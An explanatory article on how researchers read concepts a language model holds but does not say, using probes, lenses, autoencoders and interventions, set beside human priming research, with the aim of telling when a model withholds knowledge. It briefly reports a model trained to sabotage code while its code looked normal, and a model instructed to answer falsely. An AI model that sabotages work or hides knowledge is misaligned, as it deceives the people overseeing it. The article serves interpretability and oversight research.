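# Concepts a language model holds but does not express, and what they reveal about knowledge it withholds

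## What it means for a model to hold a concept it does not say

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, in which researchers often find latent concepts, meaning concepts that do not appear in the model's output. Some are steps towards an answer, while others have no visible bearing on the task. People who oversee these models want to know when the output leaves out relevant knowledge the model has. A latent concept is often not evidence of this, although it can look like evidence at first.

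In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers could read it from the middle of the network. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of models, put the same question to a Qwen model, which also answered correctly without writing out any reasoning.

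The model held the concept "spider" in some sense and used it without including the word in its output, but we wouldn't call that keeping a secret. Explaining exactly why requires some technical concepts.

### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and writes its output one token at a time. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Within a layer, the attention heads move information between positions, while other parts work on one position at a time. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and it serves as a shared memory because every layer reads from it and writes to it. An activation is the vector's value at one layer and one position, written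 h_ℓ for layer ℓ.

At the first layer the activation carries little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer it has become something from which the model can predict the next token directly. A fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, does this final step. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the last activation gives every token a score:

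next-token probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(h_final))

"Norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the spider example, "8" gets the highest probability. This arithmetic doesn't require the intermediate layers to hold anything a person could read.

Models often hold concepts they do not say, and the usual explanation is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from older word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction represents the change of gender. An activation can then carry several concepts at once, as a sum of vectors of different lengths. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this explanation. One well-known set of word vectors solved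 75% of the puzzles in one analogy test but under 30% in a larger one. Some models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, so models do not represent every concept as a direction. The weaker claim that they represent some concepts this way has plenty of support but is hard to refute.

Whether researchers find a concept also depends on how they define it. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Researchers trying to read off whether a square held a black or a white disc succeeded only 62–75% of the time, but they reached 99% when they looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead. The model had stored the information in terms of whose turn it was. A failed search therefore shows only that the concept is missing in the form the researchers assumed, and the model may still hold it in another form.

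### Instruments that read

The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recover one chosen property from them. They collect activations from many texts, label each text for the property, and fit the classifier to the labels. In the simplest case, the probe is a single direction w with a threshold, and it scores an activation vector h as w · h + b. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small neural networks as probes. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had produced any tokens, and trained the probes to predict features of its eventual response, such as length, from those activations alone. The probes predicted these features well.

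The researcher chooses in advance which property a probe should detect, and the probe may instead detect something that is merely correlated with it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models judge cause and effect, sets a stricter standard for using the word "encode". The probe must recover the right answer, and it must recover the opposite answer when a minimal edit to the text reverses the causal direction. Control probes of the same shape, including one along a random direction, must do no better than chance.

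The logit lens needs no training. It takes the unembedding matrix, which the model itself applies only at the end, and applies it early:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens produces a ranked list of words for any layer. It assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the network and increasingly false in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, which produced the spider reading, corrects for the difference. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a model that was writing about a sport while avoiding the word "ball", and produced "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". Halfway through the network, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a score of 0.54, while the logit lens returned bits of punctuation for the same activation.

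A sparse autoencoder works without a chosen property or a vocabulary. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Dz

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, which researchers call features, z gives the strength of each feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and a z that is mostly zeros. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warn that such a dictionary may split one concept over several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one. An inactive "spider" feature would therefore be poor evidence that the model was not representing a spider.

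Probes, the logit lens and autoencoders show, at best, that information is present in a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Instruments that write

Steering adds a concept's direction v to the activation, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The best-known case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the feature's activation, the model's text drifted towards the bridge. This proves that the model responds to the feature, but not that it was relying on the feature beforehand, because a large enough increase can produce effects that never occur in normal use.

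Ablation goes the other way and removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h′ = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

If removing a component changes the output, the model seems to have needed that component. But the removal may have damaged the network more generally, so a careful experiment also removes random directions for comparison. The model may also hold the same information in two places, in which case the output stays the same even though the model was using the component.

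In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that a probe that reads truth from a model's activations can be accurate even though most of what it reads plays little part in what the model does. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to give wrong answers about factual statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break an existing truth probe's direction into features, and ablated the features in groups of equal size. Ablating features that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's choice between "True" and "False" flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Only about one in eight of the probe's top features also weighed heavily in the model's choice.

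A swap replaces one concept with another. Take the directions for "spider" and "ant", v_s and v_t, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The coordinates of the activation along the two are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has). The swap exchanges those two numbers and leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions alone:

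h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the entries of c. The attraction of this test is that it makes a specific prediction. Damage to the network could easily have turned "8" into some worse answer, but there is no reason for damage to produce the number of legs on an ant.

Even a successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses the edited direction to produce its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which the direction mixes two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other drives the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first to the second, which changes the answer through a pathway the model never uses on its own. Results are more convincing when several kinds of intervention agree.

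### Four questions

With these instruments in hand, the loose statement that a model "has a concept in mind" comes apart into four questions:

1. Do the activations encode the concept, in the sense that someone can recover it from them and the controls fail?
2. Is the concept ready for report, that is, held in a form the model could put into words if the occasion arose?
3. Does the model use it, so that changing the concept changes the output accordingly?
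4. Is the model withholding it? This requires that the model knows something, that it bears on the question asked, and that the model is disposed not to say it.

It is tempting to treat these as rungs on a ladder. They aren't, and each gap has a clear example.

Take the length of a coming response. The probes of Dong and colleagues predicted it well from the prompt's activations. When the researchers asked the models themselves to estimate how long their answers would be, the estimates of the base models, which had no training in following instructions, had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the instruction-trained ones did only slightly better. The activations encoded the length, but the models could not state it. (These were small models of 2023 and 2024, and a cleverer question might have drawn out more.)

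A model can also hold a concept that it could report but that has no effect on its current task. In another of the Anthropic experiments, Claude read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The word "Spanish" was readable from its activations about equally often in all of them. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named the language as French, and its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something in the network must have been tracking the language to do this, but according to *Verbalizable Representations* it was not the component that could be put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares an idle readout like this to a scoreboard, which follows the game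 without affecting it.

Information can also be present without being used in simpler networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, yet ablating that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket it had to match lowered accuracy by almost 97 percentage points, compared with about one for a random position. The separation is not completely clean, since further interventions suggested that the attention step uses some of the same geometry as the depth information.

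A model can also use a concept that it can't readily report. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two into 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so it gave its explanation without access to the procedure it had just run. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that transplanting certain activations in image models flips the model's count of objects, although probes can barely detect the count in those activations.

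In the spider example, the model left out the word "spider" because nobody had asked for it, which is different from withholding it. The model had encoded the concept, could have reported it, and used it. But the question asked for a number, "8" answers it completely, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was disposed against saying "spider".

Harder cases arise when the activations point to a better answer than the one the model gives. *Causal Tongue-Tie* measures this gap as the accuracy of the probe minus the accuracy of the model's ordinary "Yes" or "No" on the same items. A positive gap is equally consistent with a model that conceals the right answer and one that fails to carry it through to its output. Suspicious vocabulary does not settle the question either. Anthropic found "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" among the readable concepts of a model that its researchers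 had trained to sabotage code, even when the code it was writing looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed none of this, so the words are a real sign that something is wrong, but a single word such as "fraud" does not identify which fact the model knows and withholds.

### Stored knowledge and active concepts

The word "knows" in the fourth question is ambiguous because a model can carry information in two places. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations exist only while it processes a particular text. Claude's weights always store the fact that spiders have eight legs, but the concept "spider" was active only when Claude processed the prompt about webs. The fact about legs is also a proposition, which can be true or false, unlike the concept "spider", which asserts nothing on its own.

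Knowledge in the weights can be surprisingly hard to get at. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article up to the point where the answer came, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To find out whether the model knew the fact, they put four questions without that context, in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk?). With g(q) as the share of correct answers to question q over repeated tries, the two standards are:

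stored: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt with context

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The authors call the first of these "encoded", by which they mean stored in the weights, and they don't examine activations. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the models tested recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

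*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports a similar view with evidence from training. A model often gives the correct answer to a factual question only occasionally, because it assigns that answer a low probability. Rewarding the model for those rare correct answers made its recall reliable without teaching it the facts again.

Neither a wrong answer nor an unspoken concept is enough to show that a model is withholding knowledge. A model that gives a wrong answer about the Boardwalk may have the fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it, which is a failure of memory and involves no disposition to withhold the fact. A researcher who finds "Oasis" in the activations has found a band name that the prompt brought up, but needs a separate test to find out whether the model knows where the band first played.

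## Priming and spreading activation in people

A prompt can also bring up concepts that people never mention. Psychologists have studied these since the early 1970s, mostly through priming, in which an earlier stimulus affects how someone processes or produces a later, related one. They infer that a concept was active from reaction times and from the words that people recall or say by accident, because they cannot read "Oasis" out of a brain as a researcher can read it out of a model's activation with a lens.

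In the standard demonstration, *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed twelve high-school students two strings of letters at a time, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both strings were words and "no" otherwise, a task psychologists call lexical decision. Some pairs were common associates, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The researchers shuffled the same words into unassociated pairs, such as BREAD and DOCTOR or NURSE and BUTTER, so that only the relation between the words changed. The remaining pairs contained at least one nonword, such as MARB.

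The students took 855 milliseconds on average to accept an associated pair and 940 for an unassociated one. Eleven of the twelve were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs. In a second experiment, twelve other students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both nonwords. They took 1,055 milliseconds for associated words and 1,172 for unassociated ones.

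Neither task required people to notice that bread goes with butter, but the association still affected their responses. Meyer and Schvaneveldt offered two explanations. Retrieving a word might send a "spread of excitation" to nearby places in memory, making the words stored there easier to retrieve. Or memory might work like a magnetic tape, with less distance to travel between related words. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

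### Spreading activation

Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed the idea of spreading activation into a general theory in 1975, building on computer simulations by Ross Quillian. They described memory as a network of concepts, or nodes, joined by links of differing strength. Reading or thinking of a concept activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links, more of it along the stronger ones. It weakens with distance, as Koriat (1981) also describes, and decays with time or when the person turns to something else. Activation that reaches a node from several directions adds up. In their theory, a memory search ends when activation from two starting points meets and the sum reaches a threshold. The person has then found a connection and can evaluate it.

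A bare version of the arithmetic, leaving out decay, is:

a_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i

where a_i is the activation of concept i and w_ij is the share of it that the link from i to j passes on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone reads "lion", which gives that concept an activation of 1.0. "Lion" passes 0.6 to "tiger", which passes half of that, 0.3, to "stripes". If a concept needs 0.4 before the person can readily name it, "tiger" is above the threshold, while "stripes" is active but below it. A second cue, such as a remark about zebras, could then add 0.3 to "stripes", raising it to 0.6 and over the threshold. But if the activation of "stripes" has fallen to 0.05 by the time the second cue arrives, the total is only 0.35, and the person still can't readily name it.

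In this example, a concept must reach the threshold to be named, which goes a little beyond the threshold's role in the 1975 theory. Reder (1983), in *What Kind of Pitcher Can a Catcher Fill?*, found support for a threshold on the activation of the concept itself. Her participants read sentences that ended in an ambiguous noun, such as "The dentist, who filled cavities, marched in the drill". The verb requires the military sense of "drill", but "dentist" primes the tool sense. People understood a sentence faster when its beginning primed the right sense, and misread it more often when it primed the wrong one. The effects of priming added up, as they should if each cue moves a concept closer to a threshold.

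Balota and Paul (1996), in *Summation of Activation*, tested addition more directly by showing two primes before a target. LION and STRIPES together sped up responses to TIGER by about the sum of their separate effects. So did KIDNEY and PIANO before ORGAN, although they relate to different meanings of the word. When participants had to judge whether the words were related, however, pairs like KIDNEY and PIANO helped by less than the sum, so whether the effects add depends partly on the task. Results also differ between experiments. Brodeur et al. (1994), in *Investigating the effects of multiple primes*, found that four primes helped more than one in lexical decision but not when people read the target aloud, whereas Balota and Paul found addition in both tasks.

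Later versions of the theory kept the network but changed the details. In Anderson's (1983) version, the concepts in a person's working memory are the sources of activation, so what someone is thinking about determines what else becomes easy to retrieve. Researchers still use this approach. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses simulated priming on networks of word associations to compare the biases of people and language models.

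### Automatic and deliberate priming

After reading BREAD, a person might recognise BUTTER quickly because BREAD had activated it, or because they expected a related word. In 1977, James Neely separated these two explanations by setting expectation against association. He showed participants a category name and then a string of letters, and asked whether the string was a word. He told them that after BODY they should usually expect part of a building, such as "door". Sometimes a part of the body, such as "heart", appeared instead.

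When the target appeared only 250 milliseconds after the start of the category name, people recognised "heart" faster, though they had no reason to expect it, but were no faster to recognise "door". At 700 milliseconds, they recognised "door" faster and "heart" more slowly than after a neutral row of Xs. Neely concluded that activation spreads quickly, without intention and without slowing responses to unrelated words, while expectation takes longer to set up and slows responses to anything unexpected. An association can therefore affect recognition within a quarter of a second, before deliberate expectation overrides it.

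People can also use the relation between two words after the second one has appeared. Hoedemaker and Gordon (2017), in *Onset and timecourse of semantic priming*, call this retrospective priming, unlike the prospective priming that activation and expectation produce. In lexical decision, for example, a target that seems related to the prime must be a word, because a nonword has no meaning that could relate to it. The person can press "yes" on that evidence alone.

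This habit of checking complicates a test of spreading activation called mediated priming. "Lion" and "stripes" are related mainly through "tiger". If activation spreads, reading "lion" should make "stripes" slightly easier to process, even though "tiger" never appears. David Balota and Robert Lorch reported in 1986 that it does when people read the target aloud, but they found no effect in lexical decision. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, suspected that checking was masking the effect. "Stripes" does not look related to "lion", so someone who checks gets a false hint that "stripes" is a nonword, which cancels the small benefit. When they removed the obviously related pairs from the list, so that checking no longer helped, the effect appeared in lexical decision too.

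"Tiger" is an unspoken intermediate step that affects what comes next, much as "spider" was between the web and the number 8. But the researchers didn't observe "tiger" directly. They inferred it from a difference of a few milliseconds in response time to another word, and that difference has a rival explanation.

### The compound-cue account

Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon proposed in 1988 that priming happens without spreading activation. In their account, a prime such as BREAD has no effect on a target such as BUTTER until the target appears on the screen. The two words then form a single compound cue in short-term memory, which the person compares with everything in long-term memory. If the overall match is good, the compound feels familiar and the person answers "yes" quickly.

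In one version, the familiarity of prime P and target T together is:

F(P, T) = Σ_k S(P, k)^w · S(T, k)^(1−w)

S(P, k) is the strength of the connection between the prime and item k in memory, and w is the weight on the prime. Because the formula multiplies the two strengths, an item contributes a lot only if both words connect to it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that memory holds only "bread", "butter", "nurse" and "doctor". Each word connects to itself with strength 1, to its partner with 0.6 and to the other two with 0.1, and w is one half. BREAD with BUTTER then has a familiarity of about 1.75 and NURSE with BUTTER about 1.12, so the associated pair is more familiar without any earlier activation of "butter".

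The account can also cover "lion" and "stripes", since both connect to "tiger" in memory. It has more trouble with longer chains, because the two ends no longer share an associate. Timothy McNamara reported in 1992 that "mane" primes "stripes" through "lion" and "tiger", a result that favours spreading activation. McKoon and Ratcliff replied that supposedly indirect pairs often have a weak direct association, in which case no chain is needed to explain the priming. No experiment has settled the dispute, partly because the effects are small and partly because nobody can be sure that two words have no direct link in a person's memory.

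Everyone agrees that people respond faster to related words. The dispute is over whether a fast response shows what was active in the mind earlier. A quick "yes" to BUTTER is good evidence that the person associates it with bread, but weaker evidence that "butter" was already active while they were reading BREAD.

### Recalling a word that was not on the list

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) found a more dramatic effect of associations. They read people lists of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", all associated with a word that was not on the list, "sleep". When asked to recall the list, people included the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment, which used twelve-word lists, and 55% of the time in the second, which used fifteen-word lists. In the second experiment, they recalled words that were on the list 62% of the time. Many participants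 said they distinctly remembered hearing the missing word.

Spreading activation gives a natural explanation. Each word on the list activates "sleep" a little, this activation adds up, and the person later mistakes the active concept for a memory of hearing the word. But the effect varies greatly between lists. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built the same way in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of people falsely recalled "window" or "sleep" after the relevant lists, but only about 10% falsely recalled "king". Knowing that a list consists of one word's associates therefore does not reliably predict whether a given person will produce that word.

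In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, some participants saw each word on a list for only 20 milliseconds. They later falsely recognised a related word that was not on the list, even when they could not recognise the words they had seen.

Yet activation left over from the list cannot be the whole explanation, because it fades too fast. In *The roles of spreading activation and retrieval mode in producing false recognition*, Meade, Watson and colleagues gave people the same lists and then tested the missing word in two ways. In lexical decision, the word showed priming only if it appeared within about a second of the end of the list, but false recognition was strong at every delay. Trying to remember must therefore reactivate the word, perhaps by reactivating the list's theme. A concept can become inactive and then active again when a question calls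 for it, so a single measurement taken while it is inactive would miss it.

### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious processing

In these experiments, a word can affect someone who is unable to report it. A person might fail to report a stimulus because its signal is too weak or because they aren't attending to it. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) built a classification around these two reasons in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*.

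Processing of a word is subliminal when the signal is too weak to set off lasting activity across the brain, for instance because another image appears almost immediately after the word and masks it. The person cannot report the word even when they are paying attention. The word may still activate its meaning and prime a related word, but the activation is gone within a second or two.

Processing is preconscious when a signal is strong enough that a person could report it, but their attention is elsewhere. The brain keeps the content in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds, and the person becomes aware of it only if attention turns to it before something else erases the buffer.

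When a signal is strong and the person attends to it, processing becomes conscious. Activity spreads to frontal and parietal areas, and the person can keep the content in mind for as long as they like, report it, or act on it deliberately. Dehaene and colleagues base this account on the hypothesis of a global neuronal workspace, a network of long-range connections that makes one piece of information available to many parts of the brain at once.

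The evidence for a separate preconscious category comes from the attentional blink, in which someone who is busy with one item on a screen fails to notice another that follows shortly after. Dehaene and colleagues recorded the brain's response to words that people missed during the blink. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the response was almost identical to the response to words that people saw, yet participants gave the missed words the lowest possible visibility rating. A strong early response therefore doesn't show that the person can report the word at that moment.

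Other researchers had argued that such experiments confuse seeing with paying attention. When they drew attention away from the stimulus in every condition, visibility tracked activity only in visual areas at the back of the brain. Dehaene and colleagues answered that drawing attention away can itself stop people from seeing the stimulus, so researchers have to ask on each trial what the person saw. The disagreement matters mainly for where in the brain conscious perception occurs. The practical distinction between a signal that is too weak to report and one that only lacks attention holds either way.

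Attention also affects subliminal priming. In one experiment with masked numbers, the priming vanished when people could not direct their attention to the moment the numbers appeared. Instructions can also change how a masked word or number influences a response. These findings count against the simplest version of spreading activation, in which a stimulus has the same effect whatever the person is doing.

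A preconscious word is already active and lacks only attention, so the category doesn't include everything a person could report. People can usually name their first school, but until a thought or question brings the name up, it is only stored, like a fact in a model's weights.

### Keeping a word back

Someone who says "sleep" may be recalling the word deliberately, or it may have just come to mind. In 1991, Larry Jacoby devised a method for separating the two, which he called process dissociation. In the word-stem version, people see the word "table" and later get the stem "tab" to complete. In the inclusion task, they should use the earlier word if they can and otherwise write whatever comes to mind. In the exclusion task, they must complete the stem with some other word, such as "tablet".

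Let R be the probability that someone consciously recollects the earlier word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically when they do not. Then:

inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R)

In the inclusion task, both routes lead to "table". In the exclusion task, a person writes "table" only if it comes to mind and they fail to recognise where it came from. Subtracting the exclusion score from the inclusion score gives R, and dividing the exclusion score by 1 − R gives A. For example, if people wrote the earlier word 70% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, R would be 0.4 and A would be 0.5.

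Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, applied the method to words flashed very briefly on a screen. People told to avoid the flashed word used it more often than if they had never seen it. The word was active enough to influence their answers, but they did not know it was the word to avoid. According to McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke (2011), even free recall has an automatic part. When they divided people's attention during study, people reported fewer words that they remembered seeing, but just as many that they merely knew had been on the list.

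To leave a word out deliberately, a person has to know that it is the word to leave out; having it active isn't enough. Recollection lets people tell apart items from different sources, while familiarity doesn't help if the items are equally familiar (Yonelinas, 2001). People told to exclude certain words can therefore hold back the ones they recollect, but may still produce a word that is merely active.

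The exact estimates warrant some caution because the equations assume that A reflects an automatic process. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the test and with whether people gave the test their full attention. An automatic influence should have stayed the same. The failures under exclusion, in which people produced the word they were trying to avoid, are more secure because they don't depend on the equations.

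Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1987) studied what happens when people know which concept to avoid. They asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, the students thought of a white bear more than once a minute. When the researchers then told them to think of a white bear, they did so more often than students who had been allowed to think of it from the start. In a second experiment, giving people a single distracting thought, a red Volkswagen, reduced this rebound.

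Wegner later explained the result with two processes. One looks for something else to think about, and the other checks for the forbidden thought, which keeps that thought somewhat active. Finding distractions takes much more effort than checking, so suppression should fail when the person is under pressure. In 1992, he and Ralph Erber found that people who had to answer word associations quickly often blurted out the word they were trying to suppress. An instruction to avoid a concept can therefore activate it, so its activity is weak evidence that the person has something to hide.

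### From words to conduct

In nearly all these experiments, an active concept affected how fast people recognised words or which words they produced. From the 1990s, social psychologists claimed much larger effects. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996) had students unscramble sentences. Half the students got sentences containing words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle". An assistant then secretly timed each student walking down a corridor to the lift. In the first of two runs with 30 students each, those who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds and the others took 7.30. The second run gave nearly the same difference.

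Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 participants, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others fast walking. The old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters may have conveyed their expectation through their behaviour, which would account for some or all of the slowing.

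Another famous result failed to replicate. Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people who thought about professors did better on general-knowledge questions than people who thought about football hooligans. In 2018 a group of 23 laboratories repeated the study with more than 4,000 people and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points. The idea still has some support. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies and found that incidental words had a small average effect on behaviour, about a third of a standard deviation. But that average depends on which studies were published and how they were run, and statistical corrections for this are uncertain. Large replications with a plan fixed in advance are better evidence, and several of the best-known effects have not appeared in them.

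Word-level priming has held up much better. In *Predicting semantic priming at the item level*, Hutchison, Balota and colleagues measured it for 300 word pairs and could predict how its size varied between pairs. For instance, it was larger when the first word strongly brought the second to mind. The evidence still supports averages over many trials more than predictions about one person. Jennifer Stolz, Derek Besner and Thomas Carr found in 2005 that the amount of priming a person shows on one set of trials can be a poor predictor of the amount they show on another.

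The contrast makes sense if activation has only a small effect. Deciding whether BUTTER is a word already involves the concept "butter", and the task measures time in milliseconds, so a small speed-up is detectable. How fast someone walks to the lift depends on their build, mood, habits and whether they are late, and doesn't particularly involve the concept of old age. A concept can therefore be active without affecting behaviour. Someone who has just read "Florida" and "bingo" will probably recognise "retired" a little sooner, but there is no good reason to expect them to walk more slowly.

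## Concepts that are ready for report

Researchers can look for a word in a language model's activations before the model writes anything, but they still have to work out what its presence means. One possibility is that the concept is ready for report, meaning that the model is disposed to express it under the right conditions. The model can have this disposition even if it never expresses the concept, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

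A concept can be ready for report even when the model isn't about to say it. In the example about webs, "spider" was ready for report, but the next token was "8". A successful probe doesn't prove that a concept is ready for report, because the probe may pick up information that the model can't readily put into words, such as the response lengths in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines verbalizable information as what a model does not output "but could output if asked". This is close to readiness for report, but broader. A concept is ready for report only if the model already holds it in a form it can say, while the definition also covers related information that the model would have to convert after being asked.

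### The Jacobian lens, step by step

A single text is a poor test of whether a model is disposed to say a word, because the text may never give the model a reason to say it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic therefore measured what an activation tends to make the model say across many texts.

They start with a small change. Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The later layers carry this change forward, so the final-layer activations shift a little, both at the same position and at every position after it. If δ is small enough, the shift at a position t′ is proportional to it:

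Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the final activation changes per unit change in one number in the earlier activation.

The next step is to average these tables over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the ones a model learns from in training:

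J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix for each layer. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.) The last step applies the model's own unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In effect, one fixed matrix replaces all the layers after ℓ. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction researchers can add, remove or swap. The method is approximate because it measures the effect of tiny changes to the activation, then treats the whole activation as a tiny change.

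Averaging a vector's effects across texts separates a model's general disposition from its use of a concept in one text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the same small vector to an activation in three texts raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The first text contains a question about legs, so the vector also raises "8" by 0.9 in that text, but it has no effect on "8" in the other two. The first text alone would suggest that the vector means "8", but on average the vector raises "spider" by 0.5 and "8" by only 0.3.

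A few texts are enough to compute a useful average. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the older lenses, and that more brought modest gains. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens for an open model, comes with two half-lenses that its makers computed from separate sets of 125 texts. At a typical layer, the geometry of the two had a similarity of 0.997 out of 1. The result therefore depends little on the choice of texts, though this doesn't show that the lens measures the right thing.

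### Why the older lenses miss intermediate steps

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so the activation reaches the unembedding unchanged. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it gets worse in earlier layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens tries to repair this by training. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible:

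tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. In one question, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 100 at the end). The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah".

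Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) gives an intuitive reason for the difference. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation. Fitting a prediction picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, so an activation that carries "Mars" in a question about colour also predicts "red". A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further steps such as the one from "Mars" to "red".

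The contrast is less absolute than this suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average derivative would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction:

J_ℓ = Cov(y, h_ℓ) Cov(h_ℓ)⁻¹

Here y is the average final-layer activation from the current position onwards. On this view, the Jacobian lens also approximates a prediction, but of everything the model will go on to compute, not just the next token. Nanda points to this difference too. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the lens to the current position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests.

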